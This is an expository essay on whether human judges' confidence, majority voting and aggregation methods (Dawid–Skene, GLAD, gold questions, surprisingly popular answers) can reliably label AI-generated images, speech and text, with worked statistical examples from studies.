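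Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, looked for questions on which confidence misleads. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), he asked 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, deliberately including many that people tend to get wrong. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then sorted the questions by how the group had answered. On 35 questions, at least 28 of the 41 students chose the correct answer, a majority unlikely to arise by chance. On 13 others, at least 28 chose the wrong answer. The remaining 57 had no clear majority.

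On the 35 questions that most students got right, average confidence and accuracy were within three percentage points of each other. On the 13 that most got wrong, students were right 23% of the time, but their confidence averaged 69%. Koriat also measured resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes a student's correct answers from their wrong ones. Leaving ties aside, the correct answer had the higher confidence in nearly three-quarters of comparisons on the first set of questions (average gamma correlation +0.47), but in only 38% on the second (−0.24).

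Koriat calls this the consensuality principle: confidence follows the answer most people would give, whether or not it is correct. The reversal was modest, with students about five points more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Students in the top half by overall score showed the same pattern as the rest.

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains the pattern by treating a person as someone taking a small poll of their own mind. Faced with a question, the person calls up a handful of considerations, which may be facts, associations or a vague sense that something is familiar. Each consideration favours one of the two answers and counts as one vote. The person gives the answer with the most votes, and feels more confident the more the votes agree. Koriat measures that agreement as

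consistency = 1 − √(p × q)

where p is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer and q is the remaining share. If all seven considerations agree, consistency is 1. If they split four to three, it is about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

The model also assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations for a given question. Suppose 70% of the pool favours one answer, and each person draws seven considerations at random. Then 87% of people will draw a majority that favours this answer, and will give it. On average, 5.2 of their seven considerations agree with their choice. The other 13% draw a majority for the other answer and give that instead, but on average only 4.3 of their considerations agree with it. They feel less sure because a majority that goes against the pool is usually narrow.

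This calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. When the pool of considerations mostly favours the right answer, as it does for ordinary questions, confident people are more often right, but when it mostly favours a wrong answer, the people who are wrong feel surer than the people who are right. Among people with at least six of seven considerations in agreement, about 99% give the majority's answer, so on a misleading question about 99% of the most confident people are wrong.

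Koriat tested the model by having students answer the same questions again. If confidence reflects how well a person's considerations agree, people should repeat their confident answers more often. The students repeated 95% of their more confident answers and 74% of their less confident ones. In an earlier experiment, three students guessed the meanings of the same 84 pairs of foreign words on 20 occasions. All three were more confident when they gave their usual answer to a pair than when they gave the less usual one. Because this compares each student's answers with their own, it can't be explained by confident people happening to agree with the majority.

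Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, found the same pattern as for general knowledge when people compared the lengths of irregular lines or the areas of shapes, tasks that seem closer to deciding whether a picture is real. On a set of line comparisons, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 16 points, but it exceeded the share of other participants who had given the same answer by about 5 points. Koriat (2024) concludes more generally that confidence tracks the reliability of a choice, not directly its accuracy.

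The evidence is stronger for the pattern than for the explanation. Nobody can observe the considerations directly, and the figure of seven is an assumption. When Koriat asked people to list their reasons for and against each answer, they gave about three per question. He took this to be an undercount because many considerations are hard to put into words. He also acknowledged that other theories could easily be adapted to predict the same results. For example, people may have learned how much to trust each cue, and on a misleading question they trust a cue that happens to fail.

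It is also unclear how common misleading questions are outside experiments that look for them. Gerd Gigerenzer and others argued that much apparent overconfidence arises because researchers choose tricky questions. Several studies that sampled questions more representatively found that overconfidence shrank or vanished, but others with representative samples still found it. For generated content, the share of misleading items will depend on the generator and on how people select its output. In Pavão's deliberately difficult set, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image received only about 39 answers, so luck accounts for part of the range, but some images probably did mislead most people.

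### Using confidence without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answers, judges' confidence can still help find noise. A judge who is unsure about an item is more likely to answer differently next time, and other judges are more likely to disagree. A developer who can pay for a few extra labels could therefore get them for the items raters feel least sure about, or set those items aside as unclear.

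We can't tell from judges' confidence whether the majority answer is correct. If ten raters call a portrait real and feel certain, their certainty is little extra evidence that it is real, because the same features of the portrait probably caused both their answer and their certainty. An eleventh rater who hesitantly calls it fake may be the only one who is right, and a rule that discards hesitant answers would remove that rater's label first.

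Suppose that, in Koriat's model, 70% of the considerations favour the right answer on 80 of 100 items and the wrong answer on the other 20. If a developer keeps only the answers for which at least six of the judge's seven considerations agreed, about a third of the answers remain.

| Items | Right among all answers | Right among confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary items | 87% | 99% |
| 20 misleading items | 13% | 1% |
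| All 100 items | 72% | 79% |

The rule raises the overall score by removing nearly all of the noise, but some of that noise had allowed some judges to get the misleading items right. The higher score can hide the systematic error that remains on the other 20 items, which keeps accuracy from rising above 80% however strict the developer makes the rule. Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness. So does relying on confidence that grew after a judge did research, if the research turned up more considerations of the same misleading kind.

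Gold questions can show whether more confident answers are more often correct, but a single figure for the whole test may hide a reversal. Across all 105 of Koriat's questions the average gamma was +0.24, which hides the reversal on the 13 misleading ones. A developer who wants to use raters' confidence in judging images would need gold questions for each generator and each kind of picture, and would have to repeat the check when a new generator came out. Even then, the result would apply only to a class of items. On any one unfamiliar image, a high confidence rating would not show whether the judge had read the evidence correctly or backwards.

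## Does asking more judges help?

Developers often ask several judges and keep the most common answer instead of relying on one judge's confidence. This removes noise, but its effect on systematic error depends on how the errors are spread over the items. On some sets of items, a large crowd does worse than a single judge.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its assumptions. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and *p* is above one half. The judges are also independent, so learning that one of them was right tells you nothing about the others. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the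 number of judges grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. (The theorem counts odd numbers of judges, to avoid ties.)

Adding judges can improve accuracy a lot. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the theorem by adding two judges at a time. Two new votes can change the result only if the existing votes are split as evenly as possible. When the correct answer trails by one vote, it wins if both new judges are right. When it leads by one vote, it loses if both are wrong. Starting from *n* = 2*m* + 1 judges, the majority's chance of being right changes by

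C(*n*, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*m* + 1) × (2*p* − 1)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* judges out of *n*. Going from one judge to three with *p* = 0.6, for example, adds 1 × 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points.

Only the last factor, 2*p* − 1, can be negative, which happens when *p* is under one half. Each added pair of judges then makes the majority less likely to be right. With *p* = 0.4, the majority among 11 judges is right about 25% of the time, and the majority among 101 is right about 2% of the time. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, 7% of viewers recognised the most convincing generated face as a fake. The majority among three such viewers would recognise it only about 1.4% of the time.

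### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

The theorem requires *p* to be the same on every item, but a test score is an average over items that may be very different. If raters score 60% on a test, that doesn't show that *p* is 0.6 on every item, so the score by itself doesn't justify buying more votes.

Suppose judges are right with probability 0.9 on 40% of the items and 0.4 on the other 60%. A single judge is then right 60% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6). The table compares majorities of these judges with majorities of judges who are equally accurate on every item.

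| Number of judges | Right 60% of the time on every item | Right 40% of the time on every item | Mixed items, 60% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 41% |

With three judges, the gain in accuracy on the easy items exactly cancels the loss on the misleading ones. Adding more judges helps little on the easy items, while accuracy on the misleading ones keeps falling. With 23 or more judges, the crowd scores below chance on the whole test, even though each judge alone scores above chance.

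According to *Jury Theorems*, as a crowd grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the share of items on which a judge is more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which judges are guessing. In the example, that is 40%. The entry also gives a condition under which adding judges still helps when some items are misleading. For any margin, a judge's probability of being right must be above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. Judges who are right with probability 0.6 on 60% of items and 0.4 on the rest meet this condition. Individually they average 52%, while a majority of 101 reaches about 60%, which is the limit for a crowd of any size.

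An average of 60% is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a large crowd will be. If judges are right slightly more than half the time on their worst items, the crowd's accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If they are always right on a fifth of the items and right just under half the time on the others, it approaches 20%. A majority can also score above chance when individual judges average below it. For example, judges who are right with probability 0.6 on 70% of items and 0.1 on the other 30% average 45%, but a majority of 101 of them would score about 69%.

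Response bias can create misleading items even when judges misread no cue. The judge in the earlier example calls 30% of fakes and 10% of real items fake, and so scores 60% on a balanced test. If 11 such judges vote, the majority catches only about 8% of the fakes, because six or more rarely say "fake" about the same item. It gets nearly every real item right, but its overall score falls to 54%, and with more judges it approaches 50%. Changing the question can help more than adding judges. In a two-alternative forced choice, the same judges would each score about 70%, and a majority of 11 would be right about 92% of the time. (The majority-vote figures assume independent judges and equally hard items within each class.)

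In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) work out when majority voting is the best way to combine votes. For example, if all judges are wrong 30% of the time on both classes, no other rule can beat majority voting as long as each class makes up between 30% and 70% of the items. But their results assume that judges are better than random on each class. The untrained controls in Gray and colleagues' experiments would not meet this assumption, because they recognised about 30% of generated faces.

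### When judges share their errors

Independence is the other assumption that tends to fail, most obviously when judges copy one another. Suppose 11 judges would each be right 60% of the time on their own, but after the first one answers, each of the others copies that answer with probability one half. The majority is then right about 62% of the time, compared with 75% if all 11 judged independently. With 101 judges the figure is 60%, the same as for the first judge alone, because the copied votes nearly always decide the result.

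Keeping judges apart prevents copying but doesn't make their answers independent. *Jury Theorems* lists several things that influence separate judges in the same way, including shared evidence, concepts and conditions such as noise or heat. Raters on different continents who all associate good proportions with real people will make the same mistake about the same portrait.

Krishna Ladha's 1992 paper on the jury theorem is an early example of work that describes this dependence by the correlation between each pair of judges. A standard formula in statistics shows how much such correlation costs. If every pair has correlation *r*, the average of *n* votes varies as much as the average of

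*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, 11 judges are worth fewer than four independent ones and 101 judges are worth fewer than five. However many judges the developer adds, the figure never passes five.

The formula measures how much new evidence extra votes add, but not whether they make the majority more likely to be right. In the mixed example above, the correlation between two judges across all items is 0.25, because both tend to be right on the easy items and wrong on the others. A second pool of judges might be right about 72% of the time on 80% of items and 11% of the time on the rest. These judges also average 60%, with the same correlation between them. But a very large crowd from the second pool would score 80%, compared with 40% for one from the first.

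We also can't tell the two pools apart by how often their judges agree. Two judges from the same pool give the same answer on 64% of items, both in the pool whose majority is usually right and in the one whose majority is usually wrong.

Liang and colleagues' study of generated video shows how often people can make the same mistakes. Their reviewers mistook about 40% of generated clips for real, so if errors were independent, two reviewers would both call the same clip real at most 16% of the time. For clips that had already fooled three people, the figure was 59%.

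### Crowds judging faces and voices

Gray and colleagues describe the evidence on pooling judgments of generated faces as mixed. Kramer and Cartledge, in *Crowds improve human detection of AI-synthesised faces* (2024), reported that pooling helped. James Dunn and colleagues found no gain from pooling the judgments of people with ordinary skill.

Dunn's participants judged 200 White faces, half of them generated. PsyPost reports that participants of ordinary skill were right 50.7% of the time and super-recognisers 57.3%. The researchers then simulated crowds by combining participants' answers, which improved accuracy significantly for groups of eight super-recognisers but made no difference for ordinary participants.

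Shared errors may not explain the failure among ordinary participants, because Condorcet's theorem predicts almost the same result without them. Eight independent judges who are each right 50.7% of the time on every face would together be right about 51.5% of the time (settling ties by a coin toss), a gain that an experiment of this size could easily miss. Eight independent super-recognisers would go from 57.3% to about 66%, which is much easier to detect. So we can't tell from Dunn's result whether ordinary people's errors on these faces were mostly noise or mostly shared.

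The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Pooling would help more in a study whose participants started further above chance, or in which fewer faces misled most people. The choice of faces clearly matters, since Gray and colleagues' untrained controls scored below chance on the faces in their study.

Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, add evidence against simple pooling. They averaged the judgments that Miller and colleagues had collected, and also recruited 147 people to estimate the probability that each face was fake instead of answering yes or no. Averaging probabilities keeps information that counting votes discards, because a hesitant answer moves the average less than a confident one. They still concluded that the simple average fails on this task, although methods that first corrected each judge's answers did better.

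Pooling worked much better on generated speech. *Warning*, a 2023 study of speech deepfakes, measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake seems more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing would score 50%, and 100% is perfect. Individuals scored about 74%. Averaging everyone's answers to each clip raised the score to about 96%. Giving participants examples of fakes beforehand raised the individual score by less than two points and did not improve the pooled score.

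These listeners misclassified about a quarter of the clips, but evidently they got different clips wrong, so noise accounted for much of their error. The measure also helped, because AUROC depends only on how the clips rank, and a general reluctance to say "fake" does not lower it. A developer who applied a strict majority rule to the same answers could get a lower score, and would then need clips already known to be real or fake to find a better cut-off.

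### A small crowd of experienced readers

Majority voting did best in a study of written articles. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people label 300 non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by language models under the same titles and subtitles. Some of the generated articles were paraphrased or "humanised" to disguise their origin. The majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300.

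Individually, the five were right about 79%, 88%, 95%, 96% and 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be wrong on one or two articles, so one error is about what Condorcet's reasoning predicts.

Different readers had different weaknesses. One recognised only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the humanised ones, because they relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. The majority still caught 97% of the o1-pro articles and all of the humanised ones, because the other readers didn't use the same rule. Another reader, who relied on words that AI models overuse, caught 80% of the articles by Anthropic's Claude but wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. The other four outvoted this reader too. The majority misjudged only one article, written by o1-pro, because three readers focused on vocabulary and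 sentence structure and found too little there to identify it as AI-written.

Russell and colleagues chose this crowd for its skill. They first tested five people and found one who was nearly perfect and used language models every day to edit text. They then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, who also did well. The other four in the first group seldom or never used language models for writing. They applied the label "generated" to 57% of generated articles and 52% of human ones, which is close to guessing. Adding them to the panel would probably have made it worse. *Jury Theorems* treats this as a general threat to larger groups: a judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, since the majority is right 79% of the time.

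Five readers are too few to show how common such skill is, and the models they were tested on (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro) are old by late 2026. But the experiment shows that a majority can be nearly perfect when its members are competent and look for different things.

### A crowd that talks

In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members discuss whether images and videos are real. In some posts, the poster knows the answer and challenges the others. After 12 hours, a bot scores what the community thinks and reveals the answer if the poster supplied it. On the 285 challenge posts with both a score and an answer, the community was right 72% of the time.

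The bot's score favoured the wrong answer on 25% of the posts. This is a rare direct measurement of how often a crowd gets an item wrong, although people may well have chosen unusually deceptive items for a challenge. The community called 55 of the 166 real items AI-generated but missed only 24 of the 119 generated ones. This crowd therefore leaned towards "AI", unlike participants in the face experiments, who leaned towards "real".

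Taking the majority opinion did not improve accuracy overall. Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time, and the majority of such comments on each post was right 64% of the time. On posts with exactly three of these comments, the majority was right only 45% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent judges with 66% accuracy would be right about 73% of the time. In nine of the 11 errors, the majority had called a real item AI. On posts with four or more comments, the majority was right 85% of the time.

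Elmas takes the last figure as evidence that aggregation works once enough people explain their reasoning. But the two groups are small (20 and 27 posts) and contain different posts. Posts that attract more comments may be easier to judge, so the jump from 45% to 85% doesn't show how much a fourth opinion adds.

On posts with both measures, the bot's score for the whole discussion did better than the majority of reasoned comments (72% against 64%). This may be because people can share a decisive fact in a discussion, which they can't do by voting. If one member finds the original photograph, the others can change their minds, and the crowd can get the item right even if most members were fooled at first. Only 4% of the reasoned comments traced an item to its source, but 21% of the bot's summaries of discussions mentioned such evidence. Most of those summaries come from posts where nobody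 knew the answer, so their link to the 72% is indirect. Members of a discussion can also copy someone's confident mistake.

### Checking before buying more labels

Neither average accuracy nor agreement among judges predicts how a larger crowd will perform. Before adding judges, a developer should therefore use gold questions to estimate the share of items that most judges get wrong.

The gold questions need to match the real work, as they do when checking confidence. Suppose the developer has 200 of them, collects 11 separate answers to each, and counts how many of the 11 judges were right. Questions that five or six judges got right are close to a guess, and more votes may settle them either way. Questions that nine or ten got right need no more votes. Questions that only two or three got right are dangerous, because more judges from the same pool will make the wrong answer more likely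 to win.

The developer can also see how the score changes with more judges, without paying for more labels, by drawing random groups of three, five and seven from the 11 answers and scoring each group's majority answer. In the mixed example, the score would go from 60% for one judge to 59% for five and 55% for 11. A falling score is a reason to stop adding judges. The developer should score real and generated items separately, because the overall score may barely move even when the score on generated items falls steeply.

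If the majority is wrong on 25% of 200 gold questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 31%. A panel of 11 also understates the problem, because it sometimes gets a misleading item right by luck. In the mixed example, it would be wrong on 45% of items, while a very large crowd would be wrong on 60%. Even so, the check takes only 2,200 labels, whereas going from three to 11 judges on 10,000 items takes another 80,000.

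The answers to the gold questions need to come from something other than a majority vote. In *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, Heinecke and Reyzin (2019) describe a procedure in which a crowd votes on a small set of items, the developer grades each worker against the majority answers, and the best workers label the rest. They prove that this works if each worker's chance of error is the same on every item. On the mixed items it would select the wrong people, because a judge who got everything right would match a majority of 101 judges on only 41% of items, while an ordinary judge would match it on about 72%.

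The results also go out of date. On r/RealOrAI, the odds that the community would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month over the year Elmas studied. A crowd that judged real photographs reliably at the start of a labelling project could misjudge many of them by the end.

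## Can a better way of combining answers recover what the majority misses?

A majority vote counts every judge equally and uses only their answers to the item being judged. Other methods also use judges' confidence, their forecasts of one another's answers, their performance on questions with known answers, or how often they agree on other items. Each of these methods can overturn some wrong majorities, but only under an assumption that the votes can't confirm.

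| Method | What it asks for | What it assumes | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | Answers to many items | Judges are right on average and err independently | Damage from a few careless or backwards judges |
| Gold questions | Answers to some items with known labels | New items resemble the known ones | Judges who are wrong about a whole class |
| Surprisingly popular answer | An answer and a forecast of other people's answers | An answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false | A wrong majority that an informed minority can see coming |
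| Weighting by confidence | An answer and a confidence rating | People who are right feel surer | A narrow wrong majority that is unsure of itself |

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Li and Yu (2014) explain in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* that the method describes each judge by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each answer to items of each true class. When items are either fake or real, this takes two numbers per judge, the share of fakes they call fake and the share of real items they call real. A simpler version assumes these shares are equal and uses one number, the judge's accuracy.

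The procedure goes back and forth between labels and judges:

1. Give every item the label that most judges chose.
2. Treat those labels as correct and work out each judge's accuracy.
3. Use the accuracies to work out how probable each label now is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each label by its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, the odds that an item is fake are

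(share of fakes ÷ share of real items) × the product, over all judges, of [P(the judge's answer if the item is fake) ÷ P(the judge's answer if it is real)]

On a balanced set of items, the one-number version amounts to a weighted vote in which a judge with accuracy *p* gets the weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). That is about 2.2 for a judge who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time and zero for one who guesses at random. A judge who is right 40% of the time gets −0.4, so their vote counts for the other answer.

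Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time and judges B and C 60% each, and they label a very large number of items independently. Their majority is right 79% of the time. In the first round, A matches the majority on 82% of items and B and C on 76% each, so B and C can still outvote A. But when B and C both disagree with A, the procedure now gives A about a 31% chance of being right. Re-estimating each judge's accuracy from such probabilities lowers the estimates for B and C more than the estimate for A. By about the sixth round A outweighs the other two together, and the estimates eventually settle at 90%, 60% and 60%. Without using an answer key, the procedure then produces combined answers that are right 90% of the time.

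This works because accuracy affects how often judges agree. A agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while B and C agree with each other on only 52%. The simplest explanation is that A is usually right and the other two are closer to guessing.

Purificato and colleagues list many successors to this method. One of the best known is GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009. It adds a number for each item, so the procedure can blame a wrong answer on a hard item instead of a poor judge. The probability that a judge answers correctly is

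1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the judge's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. Ability can be negative. A judge with α = −2 is right just 12% of the time on the first item, and GLAD uses that judge's answers in reverse.

GLAD can therefore represent judges who are reliably wrong, but not items that good judges usually get wrong. A judge with positive ability always has a better than 50% chance of being right, however small β gets. If 93% of viewers call a generated portrait human, GLAD's best fit will usually label the portrait human and easy to judge.

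### Why the votes can't say which labels are true

In the example with A, B and C, every combination of votes would be exactly as probable if A were right 10% of the time, B and C were each right 40% of the time, and the true label of every item were the opposite of what the procedure concluded. Every pair of judges would also agree just as often. More items or more judges would not help distinguish the two explanations, because the votes would have the same probabilities under both.

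The votes alone cannot show whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong, so a method needs a further assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones: every judge is right at least half the time, judges are right at least half the time on average, or one particular judge is. In practice, the procedure's starting point often serves the same purpose. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts by assuming that most annotators label consistently, which keeps the procedure close to the explanation in which they are right. Starting from the majority vote has the same effect.

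Assuming that judges are right on average is sensible for ordinary labelling work, because people asked whether a picture shows a cat or a dog are rarely below chance as a group. But in Miller and colleagues' experiment, White American adults were right about 43% of the time on White faces, so the assumption would have been false for the items where a correction was most needed.

Judges who are right on average may still not err independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the independence of judges' answers, given the true label, the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model. Suppose three raters all follow the same rule of thumb, which is right on 60% of items, and two others judge independently and are right on 80%. The three always agree, so they always win the vote, and the model's fitting procedure estimates their accuracy at 100%. The two better raters match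 the rule on only 56% of items, so their estimated accuracy is 56% and their votes have no effect. Further rounds never change the combined answers, which remain right on 60% of items.

Even without such a clique, the procedure fails if every judge finds the same items misleading. In the last section's mixed example, each judge agrees with the majority vote of 101 judges on about 72% of items but is right on only 60%, so the procedure would overestimate everyone's accuracy. It would also weight all the judges about equally, so its answers would be much the same as the majority's.

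### What gold questions add

Even a modest number of gold questions can show whether the judges who always outvote the others are usually right or usually wrong. If they get 40% of the gold questions right, we should reverse their answers on similar items, but not if they get 60% right. We need more gold questions when the judges' accuracy is closer to 50%. A judge who is right 40% of the time has about a 24% chance of getting at least half of 20 gold questions right, but only about a 3% chance of getting at least half of 100 right.

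A developer can use the scores to select judges or to weight them. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes both options for an app where people label medical images, some with known answers. Selection is simpler, but it discards the information in answers from judges who are reliably wrong.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, show how much weighting judges' votes can help in theory. If competent judges are right 60% of the time and the others could be wrong every time, their condition guarantees that a majority vote becomes reliable as judges are added only when more than 83% of the crowd is competent. An ideally weighted vote needs only enough judges whose accuracy differs from 50%, in either direction. But the ideal weights depend on each judge's accuracy, which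 has to be measured with gold questions, and the result assumes that judges err independently on each item.

Gold scores are also averages over the gold items, so they may not predict a rater's accuracy on other items. Suppose a developer tests raters on faces from an older generator that often distorted features. The raters who look for distortions get 90% right and receive the largest weights. If a newer generator produces faces that are better proportioned than real ones, these raters will make the most mistakes, and weighting will make the combined answers worse than an equal vote.

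Even when the gold items match, a rater's score on them is weak evidence about any one item. If raters are right about 80% of generated landscapes, their answers will get positive weight on all the landscapes, including the few that nearly everyone gets wrong. The answer key can be wrong too. Purificato and colleagues warn that experts and gold labels are subject to the same human uncertainty as other annotations. For generated images, the developer can avoid this by recording where each image came from, but there may be no such record for a question like which of two essays is better.

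### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that needs neither an answer key nor a record of earlier answers. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that more people gave than the group predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

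The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who say no tend to know that the capital is Harrisburg. They can guess that many others don't know this, while people who say yes have no reason to expect much disagreement.

The paper works this out for ideal respondents, who reason correctly from what they know. Suppose two-thirds of people say yes when Philadelphia is not the capital, but 20 in 21 (95%) would if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which of them applies. Before consulting their own memory, they also think there is a 7 in 12 chance that Philadelphia is the capital.

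Someone whose memory favours yes raises that chance to two-thirds and predicts that 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67%, or 86%, will say yes. Someone whose memory favours no puts the chance at one in six and predicts 1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67%, or 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but 67% say yes. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because 33% chose it and the group predicted 19%.

The table compares this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The paper's numbers were chosen so that the votes and confidence are identical for both questions.

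| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share saying yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

No rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because it would have to give them the same answer. The predictions supply the information needed to tell the two questions apart.

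The method succeeds when an answer gets more votes if it is true than if it is false. Each person's prediction is then a mixture of the right answer's actual share and the smaller share it would have had if it were wrong, so the average prediction is too low for the right answer unless everyone gives that answer. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that people's evidence can favour the same answer whether it is true or false, as long as it favours that answer more when it is true. The proof also assumes a very large crowd whose members know both shares.

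This condition distinguishes between two kinds of judge described in the first section. The informed but reluctant judges called 30% of fakes and 10% of real photographs fake. If they know these rates, they will predict that between 10% and 30% of votes on every photograph will be "fake". A fake gets 30%, which is more than predicted, and a real photograph gets 10%, which is less, so with a large enough crowd the surprisingly popular answer is right every time. A majority vote would call everything real and score 50%.

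The backwards judges called 10% of fakes and 30% of real photographs fake. They don't know that they are reading the evidence backwards, so suppose they expect 30% of judges to call a fake "fake" and 10% to call a real photograph "fake". Their predictions fall in the same range as before, but now fakes get fewer "fake" votes than predicted and real photographs get more. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore wrong every time, while the majority is wrong half the time. Items vary more than this in practice, but the example shows that the method can repair a response bias and make a misread cue more harmful.

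### How well it works with real people

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. They asked three groups of students and other volunteers whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, and gave 80 trivia questions to online workers. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks. Overall, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote, and it made 48% fewer on the state capitals.

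The art results show how the method can correct a shared bias. Most people assume that an unfamiliar painting is cheap, and they are usually right. The average professional had a 30% chance of saying that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority said so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

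The size of the improvement depends on the questions. The state-capital questions named the most populous city, which is a tempting wrong answer in many states. The researchers chose trivia questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot. An ordinary mix of questions would have fewer wrong majorities to correct. The method reduced errors on the trivia by only 14%, partly because most of the predictions were close to an even split and gave little basis for overturning a majority.

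In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on events that had not happened yet. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Predictions | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| The same games, best scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
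| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| The same races, best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The method came first in every group that had shown some expertise, but it beat the runner-up by only one to seven events. It did not clearly help people without that expertise. It did worse than the majority (71.8% against 77.3%) for people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics.

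A better way of combining answers cannot recover information that no rater has. If no rater knows how to recognise a particular fake, the few who call it fake are guessing, and their predictions of how others will answer are no better informed than anyone else's. Prelec and colleagues accept that their method can at best give the answer that fits the available evidence, and that this evidence may be misleading.

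The method can also fail when some people know the answer but don't realise that others lack it. Rutchick and colleagues give the example of whether Reno is east of Los Angeles. Suppose 30% correctly say that it isn't and expect only 15% of people to agree with them, while the other 70% expect 10% to say so. The average prediction for the right answer is 11.5%, below its actual 30%, so the method picks it. But if the people who know the answer think it is common knowledge and expect 90% to agree, the average prediction rises to 34%. The right answer is then less popular than predicted, so the method rejects it. With these numbers, the method fails once the knowledgeable group expects more than about 77% agreement. Raters who spot six fingers on a hand may easily make the same mistake by assuming that everyone else will see them.

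Even rough predictions can be useful. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked 720 online workers to compare countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. Some workers only had to predict which answer would be most common. Votes and predictions could each be no better than random alone, but combining them gave significantly better results. However, the researchers used 15 questions with known answers to decide how to convert these rough predictions into numbers, so they did not work entirely without an answer key.

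None of these experiments used generated images or text. To test the method on such material, researchers would need to ask viewers to predict what others will say about each item, and to include items from classes where viewers score below chance. I expect the method to improve accuracy with reluctant judges, but the predictions could reduce it when people take a cue to mean the opposite of what it does.

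### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence ratings are easier to collect than predictions, and weighting votes by confidence sometimes lets a knowledgeable minority win. Based on the error reductions that Prelec and colleagues report, confidence-weighted voting made about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority on the questions where they measured confidence, while the surprisingly popular method made about 36% fewer.

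A minority can win a confidence-weighted vote only if its members are much surer than everyone else. In the Reno example, Rutchick and colleagues suppose that the 30% who are right have an average confidence of 4.5 on a five-point scale and the others 3.5. The wrong answer still wins by 2.45 to 1.35. To outweigh the other 70%, the people who are right would have to be more than 2.3 times as confident, but even the maximum rating of 5 is only 1.4 times 3.5.

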